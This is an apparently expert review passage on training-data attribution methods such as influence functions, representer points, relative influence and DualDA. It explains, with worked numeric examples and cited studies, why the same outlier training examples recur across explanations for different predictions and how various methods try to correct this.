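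| Training image | Probability of its label | Cosine with test inputs 1 and 2 | Score for test input 1 | Score for test input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.99 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| Less typical cat | 0.90 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Badly fitted cat | 0.10 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The badly fitted cat ranks first on both lists, although it resembles neither input. The typical cat ranks last on both, even though one input matches it exactly, because the network has almost nothing left to learn from it.

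That last point is also the best defence of the ranking. Koh and Liang derive the same residual factor for a two-class linear model and consider it informative because it shows that outliers can dominate the parameters. If removing the badly fitted cat would change both predictions more than removing either of the others, a leave-one-out ranking should put it at the top of both lists. But its place there explains poorly what distinguishes one prediction from the other.

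### What the inverse Hessian changes

The inverse Hessian does not remove the effect of length. For a given model, H⁻¹ is the same matrix for every pair of examples, so doubling g_i still doubles its influence on every test input. Splitting the matrix evenly between the two gradients turns influence into an ordinary dot product:

g_t · H⁻¹ g_i = φ_t · φ_i, where φ = H^(−1/2) g

The dot product of φ_t and φ_i equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. For any one test input, the length of φ_t is constant, so the order depends only on the length of φ_i and the cosine. The squared length of φ_i is g_i · H⁻¹ g_i, the self-influence of the training example. An example with high self-influence therefore has an advantage on every list, just as an example with a large weight does among representer points.

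The inverse Hessian changes how much each direction counts by dividing the part of a gradient that lies along a direction by the curvature in that direction. Koh and Liang interpret the curvature as the resistance of the other training examples. Moving the parameters along a direction that many examples depend on raises the losses of those examples, which limits how far the parameters move. The parameters can move much further along a direction that few examples depend on without raising the loss much.

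This can make lists more individual. In the earlier example with points A, B and C, A led both lists because all the features had a large part in common. That common part also produces high curvature, so the inverse Hessian shrinks it. If the three points contribute equally to the Hessian, the curvature is 0.87 along the first feature and 0.11 along the second. The scores for the test input that matches B change as follows:

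| Training point | Without the inverse Hessian | With the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.065 | −0.06 |

A is still ahead, but it now needs about 2.4 times B's weight to stay ahead, up from 1.08 times. C is now harmful, although it has the same label as B. Koh and Liang saw this reversal when they trained a linear model to separate handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 counted as helpful to a test 7, because pixel values are never negative. With the inverse Hessian, many training 7s were harmful.

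The same rescaling can also put one outlier at the top of lists that would otherwise have different top examples. Dawid and colleagues explain that the gradients of typical examples tend to lie in directions of high curvature, while those of outliers can lie in flat directions, where the inverse Hessian enlarges them. For example, a model might have two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Two test inputs might have gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), which point in nearly opposite directions.

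| Training gradient | Plain product, tests 1 and 2 | With the inverse Hessian, tests 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P: (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Q: (−1, 0) | −1 and 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Outlier: (0, 1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 |

All three training gradients have the same length. With the plain product, P leads the list for one test input and Q leads the list for the other. With the inverse Hessian, the outlier leads both lists because the two test gradients share a small component.

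Damping weakens this effect. Adding 0.1 to both curvatures reduces the outlier's score from 1 to 0.5, but it still ranks first. At a damping of 1, the outlier ties with P on the first list and with Q on the second. Above 1, P and Q lead their lists again. Very strong damping makes all directions count almost equally, so the ranking is close to the one given by the plain gradient product. The choice of damping can therefore determine whether two predictions share a top example.

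### How much the lists overlap

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured the overlap. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed influence using all 24,234 parameters and a damping of 0.1. They recorded the training images with the highest positive influence on each of the 10,000 test images, then counted the distinct training images. They did the same for a linear classifier of MNIST handwritten digits.

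| Model | Different examples in first place | Different examples in the top five | Mean probability of the label, first place | Mean probability of the label, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on CIFAR-10 | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.431 | 0.511 |
| Linear classifier on MNIST | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.168 | 0.268 |

On CIFAR-10, the top-five lists have 50,000 places in all, so their coverage is just under 10 per cent. Drawing five images at random for each test input would have produced about 31,600 different images. But the lists overlap much less than those from a class-level method would. With one fixed list for each of the ten classes, only ten training images would come first, whereas Barshan and colleagues found 2,279 that did.

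These averages don't show how evenly the lists are spread across training images. One image could lead hundreds of lists while a thousand others lead one each. Barshan and colleagues show a single badly fitted digit that comes first for several quite different test digits. They also draw a two-dimensional example in which one outlier leads the list for every test point in a large region, and five other high-loss points lead the lists in the rest of the plane.

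The probabilities support the explanation by length, more strongly for the digits than for the photographs. A mean of 0.168 implies that the linear classifier gives at most about a third of its leading examples a probability of 0.5 or more for their own label, so it misclassifies many of them or comes close. The leading CIFAR-10 images are less extreme, with a mean near 0.5, and the network is merely unsure about many of them. But in a two-class model, the residual of an example fitted at 0.51 is 49 times as long as that of one fitted at 0.99, so a training example doesn't have to be an extreme outlier to dominate.

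Barshan and colleagues found the same pattern in text, using the final layer of a network that classifies surnames by language. For the network's classification of "Vasyukov" as Russian, the six training examples with the highest influence scores were all Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, among them "Tokovoi" and "Jugai". None of them ends in "-kov". They are correctly labeled, but they are the Russian names on which the network's loss was highest.

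### When the leader comes from another class

Hanawa and colleagues work out when a large norm, or length, is enough to put the wrong example first. Let i be a training example that would make a good explanation and j one that would not. Then j is certain to rank above i if:

(length of φ_i) < (length of φ_j) × cos(φ_t, φ_j)

The left side is the best that i could achieve, reached when φ_i points in exactly the same direction as φ_t. If j beats that, it beats i whatever the angle between φ_i and φ_t. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A real example never matches a test input perfectly, so j can often beat i with a smaller advantage in length. For the plain gradient product, φ is the gradient itself.

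They then checked which training images ranked first for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained on a sample of 5,000 images after pre-training on the full set. Images with very large norms were rare, but influence and the plain gradient product selected only those. The same few images came up repeatedly, whatever the class of the test image, and the cosine seemed to have a negligible effect.

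A rough calculation suggests why class can matter so little. In a space with as many dimensions as Barshan and colleagues' network has parameters, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.006 in absolute value. A training example whose gradient is 90 times longer than another's needs a cosine of only 0.011 with the test input's gradient to outscore the other, even if the other is perfectly aligned. A badly fitted frog can therefore come close to the top of a list for a truck largely by accident. Real gradients are not random vectors, so these figures indicate only the rough scale. They also suggest why a small group of examples can lead many lists without the same one always coming first, since chance differences in angle can decide which of the long gradients ranks highest for a given input.

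When representer points fail, they repeat the same list within a class, because their supporting examples normally carry the predicted label. Influence scores can favor examples with any label, so when lengths dominate, the lists come closer to being global, with a cat and a truck sharing the same examples. Users might notice the failure sooner with influence scores, because a frog is an obviously wrong explanation for a truck prediction.

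Length may not be the only cause. On Hanawa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the top training example by influence had the predicted class for only 10 per cent of test images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes, compared with 71 per cent for the plain gradient product. Dividing out the lengths raised the gradient product's figure to 99 per cent but influence's only to 12. Something besides length must therefore explain influence's low figure here, perhaps the rescaling of flat directions or an inaccurate estimate of the inverse Hessian.

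### Four cars with different lists

Sui and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They report that, for images, influence functions gave explanations similar to those from their own variant of representer points. For the four cars that got the same list from the original method, the variant filled 12 places with 11 different training images. If influence functions produce lists this varied, their explanations also seem specific to each image.

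Part of the difference may come from which parameters each study used. Sui and colleagues write influence in terms of the final layer only, where the inverse Hessian can shrink what the members of a class have in common, as in the example with A, B and C. Barshan and colleagues used the whole network, which has many more flat directions in which an outlier can differ from all the other examples. But Sarvmaili and colleagues also restricted influence functions to the final layer, on larger tasks, and the same examples still recurred often across their lists. The number of classes doesn't explain the variety either. With only cars and horses to tell apart, all four residuals point in the same direction, so one would expect more repetition. Damping could matter in either study, since it can change which example ranks first even when the model and the data stay the same.

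The size of the sample matters most. If the 2,279 leaders found by Barshan and colleagues each led the same number of lists, four random test images would include two with the same leader about once in 400 tries. The true distribution is probably less even, but if ten training images together led half of all the lists, four test images would still show a repeated leader only about 14 per cent of the time. Four test images would therefore usually produce varied lists even if the overlap were considerable. The evidence against representer points is stronger, although it comes from the same four cars, because four identical lists would be very unlikely unless repetition were common.

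### Repeated documents in language models

When researchers apply influence functions to language models, the training examples are passages of text and the test input is a new sentence, the query. A passage with a very long gradient could lead the lists for many unrelated queries. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in scaling every gradient to the same length to prevent this. Their results therefore cannot show how often the same passages would recur across queries without the scaling.

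They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then a second version of each without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For the queries that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence scores could identify the removed sentences among about five million. They compared three ways of handling the Hessian. Leaving it out, as in the plain gradient product, consistently worked worst.

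Equal lengths did not make the lists specific to the fact being explained. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", sentences that mention both names filled at most 35 per cent of the top ten places for one training collection and 26 per cent for Wikipedia. With K-FAC, the most consistent approximation of the Hessian tested, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one name.

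Of the examples in the top ten, 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these also mentioned a correct name, so the two groups overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the scaling. In a very short text, a single name accounts for much of the gradient's direction, and nothing offsets that advantage once all gradients are scaled to equal length. Such a fragment could suit almost any query about Buenos Aires, such as which country it is in or who was born there. If so, the scaling would remove outliers that appear for all kinds of queries but introduce fragments that appear for many queries about the same name.

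Another comparison gives indirect evidence that the scores share a component. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences first by their influence on a correct sentence, then by that influence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The subtraction cancels the score of any training sentence that influences both versions equally. The two rankings were fairly similar for some patterns, such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, only the subtraction brought out the relevant sentences. The plain ranking favoured training sentences that suited the incorrect version about as well as the correct one.

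They also cite an experiment by Kowal and colleagues (2026), in which ranking by influence on the loss returned examples related to generic concepts in the query instead of the trait under study. Queries that share such a concept would then tend to share their top documents. But neither result shows how often the same passages recur across queries. That would require counting the distinct passages across all the queries' lists, with and without the scaling, as Barshan and colleagues did for images.

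## Methods that tie the ranking to the individual prediction

Barshan and colleagues compared plain influence with their own correction, relative influence, by counting distinct examples. Relative influence penalises training examples that change the whole model. Other researchers have changed the example weights, the similarity measure or the final layer that they explain. Nearly all of these methods still score a training example as u_i · v_t, the dot product of a fixed vector for the example and a vector for the test input. Lists for different test inputs can therefore still repeat, and how often they do depends on the vectors each method uses.

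### Relative influence

An outlier gets a high influence score partly because a little extra weight on it changes the parameters a lot. Relative influence limits how much the model may change, gives each training example as much extra weight as that limit allows, and ranks the examples by how much this added weight changes the test loss.

One version caps the change in parameters. Extra weight ε on example i moves the parameters by −ε H⁻¹g_i and lowers the test loss by ε (g_t · H⁻¹g_i). If the parameters may move a distance of at most δ, the largest possible weight is ε = δ / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖, where the double bars stand for length. Putting this weight into the change in test loss, and dropping δ because it is the same for every example, gives:

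(g_t · H⁻¹ g_i) / ‖H⁻¹ g_i‖

The other version caps the change in overall loss. The extra weight changes the loss on any data point z by −ε (g_z · H⁻¹g_i). Barshan and colleagues cap the average square of this change over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. Under that average, the products of gradients form the Fisher information matrix, which takes the place of the Hessian here. The average square then simplifies to ε² times the self-influence of example i, so the largest possible weight is δ divided by the square root of the self-influence:

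(g_t · H⁻¹ g_i) / √(g_i · H⁻¹ g_i)

In terms of the rescaled gradients φ, this is the length of φ_t times the cosine of the angle between φ_t and φ_i. The length of φ_i, which moved outliers up every list, no longer appears in the expression.

The parameter cap and the loss cap can produce different rankings. In the earlier example with two parameters, the inverse Hessian put one outlier at the top of both lists. With the parameter cap, P scores 1 and the outlier 0.1 on one list, and Q leads the outlier by the same scores on the other. With the loss cap, the outlier ties with P on one list and with Q on the other, at 0.32. A long movement in a flat direction changes few losses, so the loss cap penalises it less.

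On real data, the two versions gave similar results. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the number of different training images in the top-five lists rose from 4,869 to about 26,400.

| Ranking on CIFAR-10 | Different examples in first place | Different examples in the top five | Mean probability of the label, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.511 |
| Relative influence, parameter cap | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.910 |
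| Relative influence, loss cap | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.920 |

Coverage rose from 10 to 53 per cent. Random lists would contain about 31,600 different images, so these lists overlap only slightly more than random ones. The count doesn't measure whether the listed images are related to the predictions.

The surname classifier gives some sign that they do. For "Vasyukov", plain influence returned six Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov, which all end in "-kov" and which the network classified correctly. Two pairs differ only in spelling "Ts" or "Tz", so the list is less varied than it looks. When the CIFAR-10 network mistook a red truck for a car, relative influence listed red cars of similar shade and shape. This suggests that those cars contributed to the error, which someone could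 test by removing them and retraining.

Barshan and colleagues ran a removal test on the linear digit classifier. For each of 100 random test images, they removed the top training example and retrained with the same random seed. Removing the top example by plain influence raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average and moved the parameters by 0.039. Removing the top example by relative influence raised the test loss by about 0.0085, roughly four fifths as much, but moved the parameters by only 0.004, about a tenth as much. Removing the test image's nearest neighbour raised the loss by 0.0048. However, the standard errors on these loss figures are between 0.0023 and 0.0028, too large to establish that relative influence finds more influential examples than a nearest-neighbour search.

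Relative influence also no longer estimates the effect of deleting a training example. In the earlier case of the three cats, the badly fitted cat's gradient was 90 times as long as the typical cat's. Leaving curvature aside, the typical cat would need 90 times as much extra weight to move the parameters equally far. Relative influence can rank the typical cat first even though removing it would change almost nothing. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone who suspects bad training data may want both rankings.

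Relative influence also takes more computation than plain influence. It needs one multiplication by the inverse Hessian for every training example, rather than one per test input, so larger models require further approximations. Outliers can still rank first for some test inputs. In a two-dimensional illustration, the region where one outlier ranked first shrank but did not disappear, while the number of other training examples that ranked first somewhere rose from 5 to 65.

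### Gradient cosine

Gradient cosine leaves out the Hessian altogether and scores a training example by the angle between its gradient and the test input's:

cos(g_t, g_i) = (g_t · g_i) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_i‖)

It gives the same ranking as relative influence with the parameter cap if the curvature is equal in all directions. It matters which quantity the cap applies to, as a derivation in Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, makes clear. Following Charpiat and colleagues (2019), they consider a small step that lowers the loss on example i by a fixed amount ε. The step is −ε g_i / ‖g_i‖², and it lowers the test loss by ε (g_t · g_i) / ‖g_i‖². This divides by the squared length, which overcorrects. The three cats show how:

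| Training image | Gradient product, tests 1 and 2 | Divided by squared length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.002 and 0.0014 | 10 and 7 | 1.0 and 0.7 |
| Less typical cat | 0.014 and 0.020 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| Badly fitted cat | 0.036 and 0.036 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

Dividing by the squared gradient length puts the typical cat first on both lists, because its gradient is so short. Only cosine similarity ranks each test input's own match first.

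In the final layer, the gradient cosine is the cosine between the two residuals times the cosine between the two feature vectors. With two classes and the same label, the first factor is 1, so only the features count. For the three training points A, B and C, representer points put A first for both test inputs, ahead of the exact match. The cosines are:

| Training point | Input at B | Input at C |
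|---|---|---|
| A | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| C | 0.670 | 1.000 |

The exact match now ranks first in each list, and no weight on A could change that, since 1 is the highest possible score. Typical inputs can still have the same top-ranked example. A lies midway between B and C, and it ranks first for any input whose feature vector is within about 12 degrees of A's. This seems acceptable because the network represents such inputs similarly.

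Gradient cosine discards the gradients' length, and with it information about how much the network learned from an example. Every training example has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the score can't replace self-influence in a search for wrong labels. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) had to leave gradient cosine out of that test when comparing nine attribution methods.

Storing a full gradient for every training example also takes a lot of memory. Yolcu and colleagues compressed each gradient to 128 numbers with random projections. Unrelated vectors in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, but the highest of 50,000 such cosines would be about 0.36 by chance. An unrelated training example could therefore outrank a related one unless the related one's gradient is fairly similar.

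### Expanding around the trained weights

Sui and colleagues developed RPS-LJE (representer point selection by local Jacobian expansion) to keep the additive form of representer points while explaining the original network, without a penalty or refitting.

It starts from the trained final-layer weights W, where the average gradient is close to zero, and takes one small step uphill to nearby weights W*. Let G_i be the gradient on example i at W*, and H* the Hessian there. Treating the average gradient as linear between the two points gives:

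0 ≈ (1/n) Σ G_i + H* (W − W*), and therefore W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ H*⁻¹ G_i

Multiplying the row for class c by the test features gives the class score:

s_c(t) ≈ w*_c · f_t − (1/n) Σ (H*⁻¹G_i)_c · f_t

Sui and colleagues divide the first term equally among the n training examples, so that example i receives:

(1/n) w*_c · f_t − (1/n) (H*⁻¹G_i)_c · f_t

For any one test input, the first part is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on u_i · f_t, where u_i = −(H*⁻¹G_i)_c. This has the same form as the score for representer points, but with a different fixed vector, so the formula doesn't prevent a static ranking.

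The new vectors may still help, because the inverse Hessian shrinks what the class members have in common, as it did when it cut A's score from 5.6 to 2.6 times B's. But the additive form now explains very little. W* is close to W by design, so the shared term is nearly the whole class score, and the terms that differ between training examples must sum to nearly zero. RPS-LJE therefore divides nearly all of the score equally among the training examples and ranks them by the remainder.

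The algebra also explains why Sui and colleagues found that influence functions gave similar image explanations. With two classes, the two rows of H*⁻¹G_i are exact opposites, and the test residual only rescales the scores, so the ranking matches that of influence functions on the final layer, apart from the small step from W to W*.

The evidence that RPS-LJE gives individual lists is qualitative. It consists mainly of the four cars for which representer points had returned identical lists. The new lists are:

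| Test image | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3749 | 4681 | 4947 |
| 8 | 168 | 2773 | 3112 |
| 12 | 4622 | 3110 | 312 |
| 16 | 3749 | 2799 | 3291 |

Training image 3749 still leads two of the four. Five of the eleven images (3749, 4947, 3112, 4622 and 3291) were also among the eight that the original method listed for test image 3 at various penalty strengths. This overlap is very unlikely to be chance in a training set of thousands. Some training images seem to have kept large fixed vectors, and others now appear beside them.

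RPS-LJE removes the dependence on the penalty. The list for test image 3 stayed the same when Sui and colleagues varied the size of the uphill step twentyfold.

### Comparing data points with a Stein kernel

Sarvmaili and colleagues avoid the model's parameters and compare data points directly. Their method, HD-Explain, uses Stein's identity, a result about smooth probability distributions. In one dimension, for a distribution p and a function h such that p(x)h(x) vanishes far from the centre:

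average over p of [h(x) (log p)′(x) + h′(x)] = 0

The bracket is the derivative of p(x)h(x), divided by p(x). Averaging over p cancels the division and integrates the derivative, which leaves only the values of p(x)h(x) at the two ends, both zero. If the data come from a different distribution, the average is usually not zero, so it can measure how badly p fits the data.

The kernelised version takes the functions h from a similarity kernel k(a, b). Applying the operation in the bracket to a and then to b produces the Stein kernel κ(a, b), whose average over pairs of data points measures the misfit. HD-Explain uses the trained classifier for p. A data point is an image joined to its label, with the predicted label for a test image, and s_a is the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to the data point a. The explanation lists the training examples with the highest κ, which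 has four terms:

κ(a, b) = k(a, b) s_a · s_b + s_a · ∇_b k + s_b · ∇_a k + Σ ∂²k / ∂a_j ∂b_j

- The first term is large when two data points are close together and the model's output changes in similar ways around both.
- The second and third compare the model's gradient at one point with the direction of the other point. Sarvmaili and colleagues conjecture that they reflect how a prediction would change if a training example lay closer to it.
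- The fourth contains only the kernel.

The default kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−γ ‖a − b‖²), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Differentiating it gives a fourth term of (2γD − 4γ² ‖a − b‖²) k(a, b), where D is the number of dimensions. Sarvmaili and colleagues give only the part containing D. In either form, the fourth term depends on the distance between the two data points and would be the same for any network, even an untrained one.

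This kernel limits how much a single training example can dominate the rankings, because every term contains k(a, b) as a factor. Each term grows in proportion to the length of the training example's gradient s_i, whereas k falls exponentially with squared distance. If one training example's gradient is 90 times as long as another's, an extra squared distance of 4.5/γ cancels that advantage. An outlier can therefore rank first only for inputs fairly close to it.

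The same factor makes the method depend on raw pixels. HD-Explain recovered the original training image for more than 80 per cent of copies with slight noise, but such noise hardly changes the distance between two images. It did worse on mirrored copies, whose pixels no longer line up with the original's. Sarvmaili and colleagues saw that its top examples matched the test image in colours, background and object position. Ranking training images by pixel distance alone would give different lists for test images of the same class, but it would ignore the model, so it would not be instance-level. Their variant HD-Explain* ties the similarity to the model by measuring distance between last-layer features instead, and it handled mirrored copies better.

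It is also unclear why a high κ should count as support for a prediction. The average of κ measures misfit, so a pair with a high κ adds to it. Sarvmaili and colleagues justify the ranking by interpreting the separate terms as similarities. They also assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and treat the labels as continuous, and they warn that these simplifications may not be valid for other uses.

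In exchange, the method needs little storage. It stores 3,082 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, while the network has about 11 million parameters. Sarvmaili and colleagues left relative influence and RPS-LJE out of their experiments because they considered such variants no fundamental improvement over the originals. They should have tested this view, since relative influence increased the number of distinct examples fivefold.

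### Replacing the final layer with a support vector machine

DualDA, the attribution method of Yolcu and colleagues, refits the final layer as a support vector machine. Training pushes the score of each example's labelled class to exceed every other class score by at least 1. It minimises half the sum of the layer's squared weights plus a constant M times the total shortfall from this margin. Each training example's attribution score is again a fixed weight times its feature similarity to the test input.

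Yolcu and colleagues show that the method amounts to representer points with a different loss, which changes the weights. An example that exceeds the margin of 1 has a weight of zero. An example below the margin has a weight of exactly M for its own class and −M for the closest rival class, however badly the classifier fits it. Only examples exactly on the margin have weights in between.

The cap alone does not prevent dominance, because ordinary representer weights have one too. With hard labels, they cannot exceed 1/(2λn), because no entry of the residual is larger than 1. Unlike the ordinary method, DualDA gives the same weight to every example that falls short. If A, B and C all fall short, their scores for the input at B are 0.90M, 0.97M and 0.65M, so B, the exact match, ranks first. The exact match also ranks first for the input at C.

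Either of two small changes would put A first for both inputs again. If A's feature vector were 10 per cent longer, A would score 0.99M for both, since the cap does not apply to the length of the features. If B and C were classified correctly by well over the margin, their weights would be zero. A training example with zero weight can't appear on the list, even if it matches the test input perfectly.

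The zeros also limit how many different examples can appear. With M = 0.1 on a collection of animal photographs, 0.1 per cent of the training images received all the credit for a prediction. In a training set of 50,000, that would leave 50 images to explain every input of a class. Yolcu and colleagues value this sparsity because short explanations are easier to take in, but sparse explanations of different predictions can be identical. Smaller values of M give credit to more examples, and on two of the three data sets they also made the lists better at distinguishing subgroups within a class.

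Sparsity makes a short list more complete. When Yolcu and colleagues tried to make representer points equally sparse by keeping only the largest weights, the resulting model quickly stopped resembling the original on two of the three data sets. On those two, the top few representer points therefore accounted for only part of the class scores. DualDA also takes only 0.2 to 4 milliseconds per test image, compared with 35 minutes for one implementation of influence functions.

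### Subtracting the class average

The algebra of shared rankings suggests a more direct repair. For inputs of one predicted class, with mean features m, subtract from each training example's score its average score over the class:

u_i · f_t − u_i · m = u_i · (f_t − m)

Subtracting each training example's average score over the class removes the differences at the class mean that kept the ranking the same across inputs. The remaining score depends only on how the input deviates from that mean. Each training example's scores now average exactly zero over the class, so no example can support every member of it.

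In the example with A, B and C, the mean of the two test inputs is (0.9, 0), and the input at B differs from that mean by (0, 0.4). The scores for that input become 0 for A, 0.016 for B and −0.016 for C. For the input at C, the scores of B and C are swapped. A no longer ranks first for either input because it supports both equally.

The new scores add up to the input's class score minus the average class score, so they now explain why this input scored higher or lower than a typical member of the class. A negative score means that a training example supports the class less for this input than it does on average, not necessarily that it counts against the class. For a fox labelled "cat", the list would show the training images that supported "cat" more strongly for the fox than for the other inputs with that label. This might help someone investigate the error, but they would also need the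 original scores to see why the network chose "cat" at all.

Subtracting the mean does not correct for long vectors. If the features of a class vary mainly in one direction, a training example with a large component in that direction could rank first for all inputs on one side of the mean, and another example could rank first for all inputs on the other side. The class would then have two static rankings instead of one. Dividing each u_i by its length would reduce this problem. For inputs very close to the mean, the deviations are so small that minor details decide the order. The result also depends on which inputs are averaged.

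Sindlinger and colleagues apply the same principle to language models, using a nearly identical incorrect sentence instead of the class average in the subtraction. Such a matched comparison cancels more of what is irrelevant, but someone has to construct it for every query.

### Which part of a shared example matters

Two inputs can also have the same top training example for different reasons. Suppose a training image has the features (1, 1), and two test inputs have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each input's dot product with the training image is 1, but it comes entirely from the first feature for one input and from the second for the other. The two rankings would look the same, and only a breakdown by feature would show the difference.

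Yolcu and colleagues' second method, XDA, breaks down a single training example's DualDA score by pixel. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a network's output score backwards, layer by layer, to the input pixels, keeping the total the same at each layer. XDA sends the DualDA score back once to the pixels of the test image and once to those of the training image, producing a heatmap for each. Adding up the test image's heatmaps over all training examples gives approximately the usual heatmap for the whole prediction.

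In one case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a wolf, but the usual map showed that the eyes and snout counted against "wolf". The top supporting examples were all wolves among grass or leaves, and the strongest opposing examples were all foxes. XDA traced the foxes' negative scores to their eyes and snouts. For two supporting wolves with clearly visible faces, the eyes and snout in the test image counted in favour of "wolf", but for two others, whose snouts were barely visible or hidden, they counted against it or hardly at all. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the network associates this kind of face more with foxes than with wolves, which a list of the wolves and foxes alone would not have revealed.

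They also checked the maps by removing parts of a handwritten "2". Three of its top five training examples had a similar arc at the top, and the other two did not. When they removed the arc, the scores of the three examples with arcs fell by about 67 per cent and those of the other two by about 51 per cent, which moved the other two up to second and third place. When they removed the base instead, the scores of the three fell by about 60 per cent and those of the other two by about 70 per cent, and the order stayed the same. Both results fit the heatmaps, but the differences are modest and come from a single image.

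Bacha and George use gradient cosine for a similar purpose, in a method they call training feature attribution. They compute how the cosine would respond to a small change in each pixel of the training image, just as a saliency map measures how a class score would respond. This gives a map of the training image for one prediction. Earlier researchers had combined the two kinds of attribution for text, where a single word, unlike a single pixel, usually means something by itself.

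Bacha and George illustrate the aim with a linear model that has to learn y = x₁ + x₂. Every training point lies on the first axis except (0, c). For a test point (0, t), a regression with penalty λ predicts t c² / (c² + λ). With c = 2, t = 3 and λ = 1, this is 2.4, while the true value is 3. The whole prediction comes from the second feature of the training point (0, c). For image networks, they report that they validated the maps by masking parts of training images and retraining, and that the maps exposed misleading patches the network had learned as shortcuts.

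A saliency map, though, measures sensitivity rather than a share of the score. Bacha and George themselves cite evidence that some saliency methods produce similar maps even after the network's parameters are randomised. Neither kind of map changes the ranking, and a different heatmap for each input could make a class-level list look more specific than it is. In the example with A, B and C, representer points assign 0.54 to A for both test inputs, all of it through the first feature, so a faithful breakdown by feature would be the same for both.

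## When a shared ranking is a true report of the model

A network may depend on the same few training examples for many of its predictions. A repeated list is then correct, even though relative influence, gradient cosine and the other repairs are designed to treat it as a fault. A method that returns a different list for every input would give a false impression of variety.

### Outliers that affect many predictions

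The simplest defence of shared rankings is that influence measures the effect of removing a training example, so an example whose removal changes many predictions should rank high for all of them. Outliers are likely to be such examples because they move the parameters a long way. Barshan and colleagues explain that removing a typical example moves the parameters only slightly and mainly affects test inputs whose gradients align with that movement.

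A test by Barshan and colleagues helps show whether the top-ranked examples do have such wide effects. They removed the top training image for each of 100 digits and retrained. The table gives the full results, with standard errors. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in loss over the whole training set.

| Method that chose the image | Rise in test loss | Movement of parameters | Change over the training set |
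|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| Relative influence, parameter cap | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| Relative influence, loss cap | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

The difference in parameter movement is beyond doubt. Plain influence exceeds relative influence by 0.035, about 11 times the standard error of that difference.

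The test losses are much less certain. Plain influence leads relative influence with the parameter cap by 0.0022, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.0035 if the two results are independent. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a deficit of 0.005 to a lead of 0.009. Barshan and colleagues call the images that relative influence selects "comparably influential", which may be true, but it would take about 1,000 test digits to detect a difference of 0.0022. Plain influence leads the nearest neighbour by 0.0058, or 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. All the methods used the same 100 digits, so comparing them digit by digit might give smaller errors, but the separate averages don't allow this.

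The last column roughly shows how widely the effects spread. If the classifier learned from all 60,000 training digits in the standard collection, 0.879 corresponds to a typical change of 0.0036 per training digit. Removing the top image by plain influence therefore changed the loss on the chosen test digit only about three times as much as it changed the loss on a typical training digit. For relative influence with the parameter cap, the ratio is about 26.

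This calculation may exaggerate the spread. If the sum includes the removed image, whose own loss probably rises more than any other, a rise of 0.8 in that loss would account for over four fifths of the squared total. A better check would be to retrain once without the image and measure the effect on every test input, which gives a whole column of the table of scores. For an image that leads 100 lists, this would show whether removing it changes all 100 predictions.

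Even the largest average effect, a rise of 0.0106 in the loss, is small. It lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.89. Under the removal reading, the first training example on a list usually changes the prediction only slightly, whether or not it also leads other lists.

Barshan and colleagues also object that seeing the same badly fitted examples for several different inputs does not inspire confidence in the model. I don't think this counts against the ranking, because users have good reason to trust a classifier less if it does depend on training digits it misclassifies.

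### How well the estimates match retraining

The removal defence applies to the actual effects of removing examples, but influence functions only estimate those effects. Researchers disagree about how good the estimates are in deep networks. *AIDE*, by Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, summarises the dispute. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found influence functions fragile in deep networks and suggested causes including a non-convex loss, an approximate Hessian and weight decay. Nguyen and colleagues cite that paper and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, by Bae and colleagues (2022), among the criticisms of attribution methods as unreliable in deep learning.

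Epifano and colleagues (2023) replied that influence functions are less fragile than this suggests. They also questioned the comparison with retraining, because retraining a deep network involves randomness. A low correlation between estimated and actual changes could be partly due to noise in the actual changes. Barshan and colleagues limited this problem by training a linear model to convergence and reusing the same random seed.

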